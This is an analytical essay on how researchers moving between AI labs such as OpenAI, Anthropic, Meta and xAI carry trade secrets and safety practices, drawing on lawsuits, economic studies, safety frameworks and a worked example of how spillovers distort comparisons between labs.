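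Epoch AI estimates that a year-old training recipe needs nearly three times as much computing power as a current one to reach the same performance. A waiting period therefore removes much of the value of recent technical secrets, though probably less of the value of a researcher's judgement.

### xAI against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on Grok, for copying confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Californians are free to change jobs, but a court can restrict the new job when there is evidence that someone took files.

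xAI sued OpenAI itself in September. In a passage quoted in Claims Journal's *Musk's xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025), it accused OpenAI of targeting people who knew its source code and its "operational advantages in launching data centers". Building data centres quickly was what xAI did best, so the claim is at least plausible about what a competitor would want.

The allegations about individual engineers were weaker. xAI said that an OpenAI recruiter had sent Li a link to a cloud storage location, and that Li uploaded source code to a personal account the next day. OpenAI replied in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that the link led to paperwork about pay and benefits, and that xAI had never alleged that Li passed the code on. Li never joined OpenAI. xAI also suspected him of revealing secrets in an interview presentation, but OpenAI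 said the presentation never took place. Another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, did join. xAI accused him of downloading source code too, but also said he deleted it before he started at OpenAI.

Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026. She wrote that xAI's complaint "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at about the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI then asked for six months to look for evidence, but Lin refused, saying the company should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

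She dismissed the amended complaint on 15 June, this time without allowing another attempt. She held that asking new hires to talk about their past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal secrets, a distinction that matters for every lab that interviews a competitor's staff (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)). In July xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The rulings for OpenAI did not decide xAI's separate case against Li.

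They also did not establish that no secrets moved. At this stage a judge asks only whether the facts in the complaint, if true, would make the defendant liable. According to Mondaq, federal courts in the region require specific facts about the use of secrets and will not infer use from someone taking a similar job at a competitor. The new employer usually holds the evidence of use, and the old employer can't search for it there until its case has survived a motion to dismiss.

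Proof would have been difficult even then, as Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out. An expert can compare source code line by line, but a training recipe produces billions of parameters that look nothing like it. xAI would probably have had to find traces of the recipe in messages, code and experiment logs.

### Apple against OpenAI

Apple's allegations are much more specific, but they concern consumer devices rather than AI models. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), filed on 10 July, accuses two of them by name.

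Chang Liu, an electrical engineer, joined OpenAI in January 2026. Apple says he kept a work laptop, found that a login fault still let him into its network, and downloaded dozens of confidential hardware files over several weeks. Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, had spent 24 years at Apple. Apple says Tan asked candidates who still worked there to bring "Actual parts" to their interviews for "show and tell".

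Another allegation, if true, would meet all four conditions for evidence of transfer. Apple says the defendants had one of its suppliers use a secret metal-finishing technique for OpenAI, after misleading the supplier into believing Apple had given permission. Apple had the technique, it was not public, and OpenAI had no hardware business until it began working with former Apple staff.

OpenAI replied in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) that it neither has nor wants Apple's secrets. It published messages in which Apple employees asked Liu for help after he had left. The messages explain some of his contact with Apple's information, but they don't by themselves refute the claim that he downloaded files for weeks.

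The messages also give a rare example of tacit knowledge leaving with an engineer. Apple still had the schematic for one design but had lost some of the explanation behind it. In February a former colleague asked Liu about a feature of the design and complained that he should have recorded the details beside it on the schematic. Liu joked that now they would never know why the feature was there.

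At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction, but he called Apple's request to inspect every relevant device a "huge ask" (Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026)). Two days later he approved an agreement that made the injunction unnecessary. The defendants promised not to use Apple's confidential information and agreed to let Apple's expert inspect copies of devices and accounts that hold it, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026).

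Davila had not ruled by then on whether anyone took trade secrets. In late October he ordered OpenAI to disclose more about its recruitment and its employees' devices, as AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reported.

OpenAI has made a similar accusation against Apple. It says an employee who returned to Apple sent more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple says it found no evidence of this.

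The xAI and Apple suits all concern people who joined OpenAI or planned to. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have sued the founders of Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab or Mirendil, so there is no comparable court record of what those founders took. The lack of a lawsuit is only weak evidence that they took nothing, because suing would have required the old employer to describe its secrets to a court and might have put off future recruits. Lawsuits also overrepresent copied files, since a company can trace a download much more easily than what someone remembers.

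### What patents show about hired engineers

Economists have looked for knowledge transfer in patents, which cite the earlier inventions they build on. In *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), Jaeyong Song, Paul Almeida and Geraldine Wu followed engineers who moved from American to foreign companies and used their patents to see when the new employers learned from these hires.

They found that learning was more likely in three situations:

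- the hiring company was less tied to its own past technology;
- the engineer's expertise was far from what the company already knew;
- the engineer worked outside the company's core technical areas.

Meta's new lab meets the first two conditions fairly well. It could discard the old Llama code, and it hired specialists in reasoning models, which Meta had never released. But it put them to work on its most important model, where the study's findings suggest Meta would learn less from them. By the same reasoning, OpenAI probably had less to learn from Barret Zoph and Lilian Weng when they returned.

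In *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), Jasjit Singh and Ajay Agrawal estimated that after a company hires an inventor, its use of the inventor's earlier inventions is about 219 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Almost half of the increase came from the recruits building on their own earlier work, and their role remained large for years. If AI labs are similar, when someone like Jiahui Yu leaves, Meta may lose part of what it gained by hiring them.

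Lawsuits can reduce the knowledge that leavers carry to competitors, even when the same people move. Rajshree Agarwal, Martin Ganco and Rosemarie Ziedonis studied American semiconductor companies in *Reputations for Toughness in Patent Enforcement* (2009). They found that competitors that hired a company's inventors built less on its technology if the company had a reputation for suing over patents. xAI's lawsuits could similarly limit what its former engineers are willing to discuss, even though it has lost twice in court.

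Patents record knowledge that someone has chosen to make public. AI labs keep many of their best methods secret, so counting their patents would miss most of the important knowledge. The studies are better evidence that people generally carry useful knowledge between companies than that they did so in any particular move between AI labs.

### Companies founded by former employees

Steven Klepper's work on the early American car industry is closer to the history of OpenAI. In *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit* (2007), he classified 725 companies by their founders' earlier experience. Former employees of other car makers had founded 145 of them. The most successful car makers produced more of these offshoots, and their offshoots tended to survive longer. Klepper argued that employees often left because they disagreed with their managers about what to build or how to run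 the company.

That description suits Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. But a successful company also attracts capable, ambitious people, who might have founded good companies wherever they had worked. Anthropic could therefore have succeeded because its founders learned a great deal at OpenAI, because OpenAI had hired unusually able people, or both.

In *Knowledge Transfer through Inheritance* (2004), Agarwal, Raj Echambadi, April Franco and MB Sarkar studied companies founded by former employees of disk-drive makers to try to measure what founders inherit. The more capable the parent company was when the founders left, the more capable the new company was and the more likely it was to survive. Parent companies that were strong in both technology and opening new markets produced fewer offshoots than those strong in only one.

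OpenAI fits that last pattern in 2020, when it had leading technology but had barely begun to sell it. By 2024 it no longer fit, because it led in both technology and sales and still lost the founders of Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Unlike disk-drive makers, these startups raised billions of dollars before they had a product, so a founder's reputation with investors may now matter more for survival than it did in either industry.

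### AI workers across 16,000 companies

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, tested whether companies gain from the AI experience of the people they hire. They used about 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 and identified 1.2 million people whose job titles or descriptions mentioned AI skills. They linked 3,502 listed American companies to the roughly 16,000 organisations their AI recruits came from.

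For each company, they calculated the average AI experience of its sources:

AI pool = Σ (AI workers as a share of source i's staff × share of AI recruits who came from source i)

Suppose a company hires three AI workers from an employer where 10 percent of staff work on AI, and one from an employer where 2 percent do. Its AI pool is the average of those percentages, weighted by the number of hires from each employer: 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.08, or 8 percent.

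The researchers then estimated how sales changed with the AI pool, holding constant the company's materials, capital and numbers of AI and other workers. The coefficient was about 0.005 on a logarithmic scale, so a company with an AI pool twice as large could expect sales about 0.35 percent higher (2^0.005 ≈ 1.0035). The researchers consider this effect large because AI workers made up only about 0.2 percent of the workforce. After adjusting for the number of workers, they estimate that the effect is two to three times that of hiring other IT staff.

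Wang and his colleagues compared companies in the same industry, not the same company before and after it hired. A well-run company may both attract people from AI-intensive employers and sell more for other reasons. They tried to rule this out by using differences in how strictly states enforce non-competes, which affect hiring but should not directly affect a company's sales. The effect was still positive, and leaving out companies based in California barely changed the pattern.

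They also report that companies gained more from hiring out of "flat" organisations. They measured flatness by dividing the number of employees by the number of management levels, up to a maximum of twelve levels, so a higher score means a flatter organisation. A company with 100,000 employees and twelve levels scores about 8,300, while a lab with 30 people and three levels scores 10. The result may therefore partly reflect the advantages of hiring from large companies, and may not apply to recruiting from start-ups.

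Little of this applies directly to frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic were private, so the study could include them only as employers that people left. It also counts a specialist who sets up fraud detection at a bank the same as one who trains a frontier model, and an average over thousands of such hires cannot show whether six people enabled Meta to build a reasoning model.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, compared each company with itself over time. When a company moved up by one standard deviation in their ranking of central employers, its market value was about 2.3 percent higher the following year, after allowing for the size of its workforce and its assets. This is better evidence that hiring patterns carry information about a company, but market value partly reflects investors' expectations. Investors may be rewarding the company for attracting well-known people before anyone has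 learned anything from them.

### DeepSeek and the need for people

DeepSeek is a more direct test of whether a competitor needed OpenAI's staff to copy the company's most important recent technique. OpenAI presented o1 in September 2024, but hid most of the model's reasoning from users and kept the training method private. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later, and published R1 and its training method in January 2025.

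DeepSeek had no known group of recruits from OpenAI. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025) and found that more than half had never left China to study or work.

Other developers' release dates point the same way.

| Developer | First reasoning model released | Months after o1 | Known staff from OpenAI |
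|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 preview, November 2024 | 2 | None |
| Alibaba | QwQ preview, November 2024 | 2 | None |
| xAI | Grok 3, February 2025 | 5 | Babuschkin |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 5 | About 14 at its founding, later Leike |
| Meta | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 19 | 12 hired in summer 2025 |

Anthropic was slower to adopt this technique than two Chinese companies with no known OpenAI recruits, which suggests that former staff weren't the main way it spread. The dates are a rough measure, because companies had different priorities and Anthropic moved researchers onto reasoning models only around the end of 2024. Meta hired OpenAI's specialists partly because it was already late, so its position in the table doesn't mean those hires slowed it down.

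DeepSeek also had a head start, because in February 2024, seven months before o1, its researchers published the method for comparing several attempts at the same problem that they later used to train R1. So o1 may have given DeepSeek little more than confidence in its approach and a reason to spend more on it. DeepSeek was already a strong lab, and a weaker one might have needed experienced people to use the same information.

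### Papers, products and copied answers

Seeing a rival's product can save a company a lot of work, even if it doesn't know exactly how the product was made. When OpenAI announced o1, it disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, and that results got better both with more training and with more time to think. A researcher choosing among a dozen possible projects could tell from this which one was worth funding.

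Papers give more detail. When DeepSeek published its R1 paper, every developer got a working method for training a reasoning model on the same day, including those that could not have hired anyone from OpenAI. After that, former OpenAI staff had an advantage mainly in whatever they knew beyond what the paper described.

Training on another model's answers is the most disputed of these routes. According to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and collected its models' outputs automatically. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek.

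If OpenAI is right, DeepSeek depended on OpenAI's work more than its staff list suggests. In the version of the R1 paper published in Nature in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but accepted that text from the web contains some of them. The main technique probably did not come from copied answers, because OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, and DeepSeek's experiment without any worked solutions produced most of the improvement in mathematics through trial and error. Copying may have helped more with the base model or with making the answers readable.

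The law is less settled here than it is for stolen files. American trade-secret law allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly, but using fraudulent accounts may count as improper means. A developer can also sue for breach of its terms of use, if it can bring the other company before a court.

These routes are cheaper than hiring and aren't blocked by non-competes, but they seldom reveal which approaches failed. To learn that, a competitor still needs someone who was there.

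## Whether safety practices moved with the staff

Safety practices can also spread without hiring, though companies have less reason to copy them than to copy technical methods. If former OpenAI and Anthropic staff brought safety practices as well as technical skills, their new employers would probably have adopted those practices soon after the staff arrived, and sooner than similar companies that hired nobody from either lab.

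The table lists the main safety practices alongside the arrival of the people most likely to have brought them. The framework versions and most of the information on staff policies come from the Future of Life Institute, which gathered evidence until 3 June 2026 and did not rate Thinking Machines Lab or Safe Superintelligence (SSI).

| Company | Safety framework: first version; version in force in June 2026 | First model report with safety tests | Outside testing | Policy for staff who raise concerns | Relevant arrivals |
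|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023; April 2026 | July 2023 (Claude 2) | Since the first Claude, but no independent audit | Published | Founders from OpenAI, 2021; Leike, May 2024 |
| OpenAI | December 2023; April 2025 | March 2023 (GPT-4) | Since GPT-4 | Published | Head of preparedness from Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Meta | February 2025; April 2026 | July 2023 (Llama 2) | More in 2026 than before | Partly disclosed | Recruits from both labs, from June 2025 |
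| xAI | Draft February 2025; final August 2025 | August 2025 (Grok 4) | Little published | None published | Babuschkin and Kosic, 2023 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | None known | July 2026 (Inkling) | Four organisations, July 2026 | None known | Founders from OpenAI, by February 2025 |
| SSI | None known | No released model | None known | None known | Sutskever and Levy, June 2024 |

Meta and xAI published their first safety frameworks within about a week of each other. Meta's recruits had not yet arrived, while xAI's two founders with OpenAI experience had joined 19 months earlier, and one had already left. Since their hiring histories were so different, both companies were probably responding to something other than the arrival of new staff.

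Staff who left OpenAI exposed its exit agreements in the press in 2024, which changed how the company treats people who raise concerns. OpenAI then published its policy on raising concerns, and in the institute's summer 2025 index it was still the only company to have done so. Anthropic published its own policy later. However, the 2026 reviewers found that the records of OpenAI and Meta did not match their policies, and criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

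### How the safety framework spread

A safety framework is a set of if-then promises, which a company draws up roughly as follows.

1. It chooses the dangers it will track, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and works out how a model could contribute to each.
2. It sets thresholds, for example the point at which a model could give real help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a weapon.
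3. It decides when to test models against the thresholds.
4. It lists the safeguards that a model above each threshold needs, such as filters on its answers and better protection against theft.
5. It states what happens if the safeguards aren't ready, which in the early frameworks could mean halting training.

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It credited the approach to ARC Evals, an outside group, later renamed METR, that tests models for dangerous abilities. Beth Barnes led the group within a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, and both had worked at OpenAI. Former OpenAI staff therefore helped create the practice, but they did so at an organisation that doesn't build models.

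The underlying idea was widely shared by then. In May 2023, *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, urged developers to test for dangerous abilities and use the results when deciding whether to train or release a model. Its authors included Christiano and people from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from MIT, led the team responsible for it. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park that November. A week before the summit, OpenAI had announced that it was writing one. Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the next summit, in Seoul.

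The three documents share one very particular feature. Each company tied its tests to growth in "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for more efficient training methods. Anthropic promised to test at every fourfold increase, OpenAI at every twofold increase, and DeepMind aimed for every sixfold increase. If effective compute grows by a factor G and the company tests at every factor k, then

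number of tests = log G / log k, rounded down

A hundredfold increase in effective compute would trigger three tests at Anthropic, six at OpenAI and two at DeepMind. Scheduling tests by compute growth is a specific enough similarity to suggest that OpenAI and DeepMind had read Anthropic's policy, or that the same outside experts had advised all three companies. Either way, it doesn't count as evidence that departing staff carried the practice with them, because Anthropic had published its policy three months before OpenAI's appeared.

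*Two Anthropics* is more sceptical, and suggests that some of the likeness may be due to large labs developing in parallel under similar regulatory pressure. This fits the dates well, since the summits explain when OpenAI and DeepMind published, but they don't explain why the labs chose such similar rules.

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Meta published its framework on 3 February, and xAI published a draft on the day the Paris summit opened. The promise is the best explanation for both, but it was not enough on its own, since Mistral also signed it and still had no framework in June 2026.

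xAI also had an outside adviser, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation. Its framework relies partly on tests that the centre helped to create, including MASK, which measures whether a model lies under pressure. This is a fairly clear trace of one person's influence, but Hendrycks had not come from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What the law added

xAI missed its own deadline for finishing the draft. It published the final version on 20 August 2025, three weeks after signing the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a week after Babuschkin announced his departure. Meta refused to sign the European code, but since January 2026 California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a framework anyway.

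The frameworks' definitions of catastrophe reveal the law's influence better than their dates do.

| Document | People | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| New York's RAISE bill, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| xAI's framework, August 2025 | More than 100 dead | Over $1 billion |
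| California's SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| Anthropic's compliance framework, March 2026 | More than 50 dead | $1 billion |

OpenAI chose its figures before California or New York had acted, and they are far higher than either state's. xAI's figures closely resemble New York's, and Anthropic's come from California's statute. Anthropic now keeps one document to comply with the law and another, the Responsible Scaling Policy, for its voluntary commitments. It says that "catastrophic risk" means something more extreme in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

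Anthropic may still have influenced its competitors through the law. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei counts the company's part in SB 53, a California law, among nine decisions that he says hurt it commercially but made AI safer. If the law was modeled on Anthropic's own policy, it did more to bring Anthropic's practice to Meta than the two people Meta hired from Anthropic.

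A newer practice seems to be spreading in the same way. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a White House accord with the industry has since advocated similar steps.

The retreat from the early promises also spread between companies, which can learn that rivals have relaxed their rules without hiring their staff. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 the third version of Anthropic's safety policy replaced its commitment to pause alone with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found similar backsliding at Google DeepMind and Meta.

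### The record company by company

Anthropic's record shows that staff brought a cautious attitude to releasing models from OpenAI, more than a specific procedure. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, when Amodei helped to lead its research and Jack Clark led its policy work. Three years later, both were at Anthropic when it held back the first Claude. Any company could have copied staged release, which was public knowledge, but few had staff who had already faced the same choice elsewhere.

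OpenAI's 2023 framework shows no sign of practices brought by staff from Anthropic, and there is too little evidence to judge the period since. In February 2026 Sam Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro would join from Anthropic as head of preparedness, OpenAI's name for its work on severe dangers. The job carries authority that most recruits lack. But four months later the April 2025 version of the framework was still in force, and the reviewers still objected that OpenAI's leaders could overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group.

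Meta published its first safety framework four months before the recruits arrived, so they did not shape it. The April 2026 version, published the day before Muse Spark, added loss of control to the dangers Meta tracks, and some of the recruits may have argued for that. But Zuckerberg's 2025 memo credited none of the people it introduced with safety work, and Summer Yue, who directs alignment research in the new group, came from Scale AI rather than OpenAI or Anthropic. California's law, which was in force by then, could also explain the addition, so there is too little evidence to tell whether the recruits influenced it.

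xAI's record shows no transfer. The company released Grok 4 without a safety report and added one six weeks later, on the same day as its final framework. The institute's reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure that connects a breached threshold to a decision about release.

Among the newer companies, Thinking Machines Lab is the best case for transfer. Lilian Weng, who had overseen safety at OpenAI, was still there when Inkling came out. Whether the law required its tests depends on how much computing power the company used. A rule of thumb from OpenAI's scaling-law paper puts the number of calculations in pretraining at six times the parameters times the pieces of data. For Inkling, counting only the parameters active for each piece, that gives

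6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Inkling is probably just above that threshold, so EU rules would require testing. California's law starts at 10²⁶ operations, about nine times Inkling's estimated training compute.

Mistral faces the same European rules and also releases open weights, but it received an F for risk assessment. It told Axios that businesses using open-weight models can build in the safety controls they need. Thinking Machines Lab tested Inkling with its safeguards removed and brought in outside testers. Its founders' years at OpenAI are a likely reason for the difference. But this compares only two companies, and the method for removing the safeguards came from a study OpenAI had published, so outsiders could use it too.

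For SSI, which has published nothing that anyone could compare with OpenAI's practices, there is too little to tell.

### Candidates who turn a company down

Amodei argues that recruitment spreads norms even when nobody leaves Anthropic for a competitor. When a candidate accepts a job because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned* (Fore, 2026) quotes a 2024 version of the argument, in which Amodei recommended putting the reasons in a document. After about five such documents, he said, the other company gets sick of hearing it and soon has a team doing the same thing.

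This is part of what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as capability. The argument is serious because the best researchers are so scarce that losing even a few hurts a company. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI investor says that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers. This kind of influence would also fail to meet the four conditions for evidence of transfer, since the person who causes the change never works for the company that changes.

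In his 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, Amodei gave interpretability as an example. He said that candidates came to Anthropic for it, that he asked them to tell the other companies, and that interpretability teams then appeared elsewhere. But Chris Olah had worked on interpretability at Google and OpenAI before Anthropic existed. At DeepMind, ordinary staff movement may explain as much as what candidates told the company. Neel Nanda worked on interpretability at Anthropic, then joined DeepMind and later led its team. His move is one of the better examples of a person carrying a safety-related research practice to another company, although Anthropic had published much of the work.

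A simple model suggests which practices could spread as Amodei describes. A competitor gains by copying one if

n × v > c

where n is the number of candidates it would win back, v the value of each to the company, and c the cost of the practice. Suppose each candidate is worth $10 million more than the next best person. An interpretability team that costs $30 million a year pays for itself if it wins back four candidates a year. A delay that costs $1 billion in sales would have to win back more than a hundred.

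Competitors have copied research teams and published frameworks, which cost relatively little, and have backed away from promises to pause. They did not rush to match a more expensive practice on Amodei's own list of decisions, Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons. Amodei told critics that these safeguards are so strict that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against the company, Constantin reported. Customers who want fewer refusals can push competitors toward looser safeguards.

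Amodei also has an interest in being believed. He has named no company that changed its practice after hearing from candidates, and asking new hires to praise Anthropic to its competitors is good publicity whether or not it works. The message may also be getting less persuasive, because competitors can reasonably suspect that Anthropic's shares mattered more to a candidate than its safety practices. At the price in Anthropic's share sale, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, according to Fore. Amodei has reportedly had the same worry about newer employees, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries*.

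### Hiring the skill and leaving the norm behind

Competitors can also recruit people for their technical knowledge and ignore what they think about safety. Meta's recruits took jobs building models, but had no formal power over when Meta released those models.

Anthropic's hiring process makes this more likely because it screens candidates for commitment to the company's mission. According to Axios' *Scoop*, one applicant recalled being asked in the culture interview how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. A writer on an anonymous workplace site had answered that they would be unhappy, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. People who fail that interview can still take jobs at Anthropic's competitors.

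Anthropic has also gained far more staff from OpenAI and DeepMind than it has lost to them. Suppose two labs each have 20 researchers who would object to a rushed release, and 15 of them move from the first lab to the second. The total hasn't changed, but the first lab now has 5 objectors and the second has 35. If it takes 10 to make managers reconsider, the first lab has lost that check and the second has gained little.

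This argument is persuasive about the superalignment team, which OpenAI dissolved after its leaders left, but less so about OpenAI as a whole. The company lost many of its best-known safety researchers, yet it scored highest of all nine companies for risk assessment in the 2026 index, with 2.54 out of 4.3, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Reviewers praised the breadth of its tests and its use of outside testers, but noted as a serious weakness that outside testing finished only after OpenAI's staff had been using the model widely for some time.

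### Staff pressure in 2026

OpenAI also still had employees willing to oppose its leaders. Researchers and other staff told Curi they had helped move the company from resisting AI regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California to require independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI said its policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology. Political backlash and safety incidents were also putting pressure on executives, so the staff may be claiming too much credit.

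Some of the pressure came from employees at different companies acting together. More than 1,000 people backed a petition on "pacing the frontier", and staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed this and other public letters. That September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) used the same phrase to call for slower progress in what models can do. By signing the same letter, employees can make the same demand of several managements at once without changing jobs. Former colleagues who now work at different labs probably find such letters easier to organise, though this is a guess.

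In October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The researchers dispute that account. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Either way, the firings may make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators, and evaluators are one of the main ways safety practices have spread between companies.

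### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then, from 2026, at Anthropic, which Coxon considered more cautious (BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026)). Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, posting that neither company was acting responsibly. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

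The resignation is unusual evidence because Coxon had recently worked at both companies. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in what was at stake for civilisation, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. If that is accurate, the two workforces differed much more in their beliefs than the companies did in their actions. This is one person's impression, however, and Coxon had been at Anthropic for less than a year.

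Several colleagues supported Coxon publicly while staying at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for ensuring that AI systems more capable than humans obey their creators (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, but considered the danger from current models low and said the company was trying its best.

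Coxon's first move fits Amodei's account of recruitment, since Anthropic's reputation for caution helped it recruit Coxon from OpenAI. But Anthropic gained someone who knew how OpenAI pretrained its models. OpenAI lost an employee who would have pressed it to be more careful, and after September Anthropic had lost that employee too, because Coxon decided to leave the industry.

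## What staff movement does to comparisons between labs

Shortly before Coxon resigned, another researcher left Anthropic partly because of a broader doubt. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) described no longer being confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. People often try to judge what the world would be like without Anthropic by looking at its rivals. Zarkesh argues that this habit also influences what the company does, because employees who believe that Anthropic is likelier than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. A misleading comparison could therefore lead to bad decisions as well as unfair assessments of the labs.

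### Why a rival cannot show the world without the lab

The problem with these comparisons follows in a few steps.

1. A lab's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the lab had never existed.
2. Nobody can observe the world without the lab, so people look at a rival and assume that it shows how companies behave without the lab's influence.
3. This works only if the rival would have behaved the same way had the lab never existed.
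4. If the lab's former staff shaped the rival, the rival shows how a company behaves in a world that contains the lab.
5. The difference between the lab and the rival is then not the lab's effect.

Statisticians call this problem interference. It can spoil even a randomised experiment, because a simple comparison of averages mixes the direct effect with the spillover. Michael Sobel showed this in 2006, and *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) cites his result.

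Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, worked out what such a comparison does measure. They studied a method that compares how much two groups changed over the same period, when a policy applied to only one of them. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, then

measured difference = effect on the first group − effect on the comparison group

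Mealli and Viviens use the example of David Card and Alan Krueger's study of fast-food restaurants. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and Pennsylvania did not change its own. Average employment per restaurant rose by 0.59 full-time jobs in New Jersey and fell by 2.16 in eastern Pennsylvania, a difference of 2.75. Card and Krueger concluded that the increase had raised employment. But some Pennsylvania workers may have crossed the border for better pay, leaving restaurants there short of staff. Mealli and Viviens point out that the difference could be 2.75 even if the policy had cost jobs in both states, as long as Pennsylvania lost more.

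A lab that hires a rival's safety researchers can widen its lead in the same way, by making the rival worse.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A lab scores 80 out of 100 on some measure of safety, and its rival scores 50. Suppose that h of the rival's 50 points came through people it hired from the lab, and that without the lab an ordinary developer would have taken its place and scored the same as the rival would have. Then

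lab's own difference = 80 − (50 − h) = 30 + h

The lab also raised the rival's score by h, so its effect on the two companies together is 30 + 2h.

| Rival's points from hires (h) | Rival's score without the lab | Visible gap | Lab's own difference | Effect on both companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 45 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| 10 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 15 | 35 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
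| 20 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 70 |

The gap between the two scores is 30 in every row, although the lab's effect on the two companies more than doubles across the rows. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell which row is true.

h can also be negative. If the lab hired away the rival's safety staff and this lowered the rival's score by 15 points, the rival would have scored 65 without the lab. The lab's own difference is then 15, but the rival's loss of 15 cancels it, so the overall effect is zero even though the lab still leads by 30.

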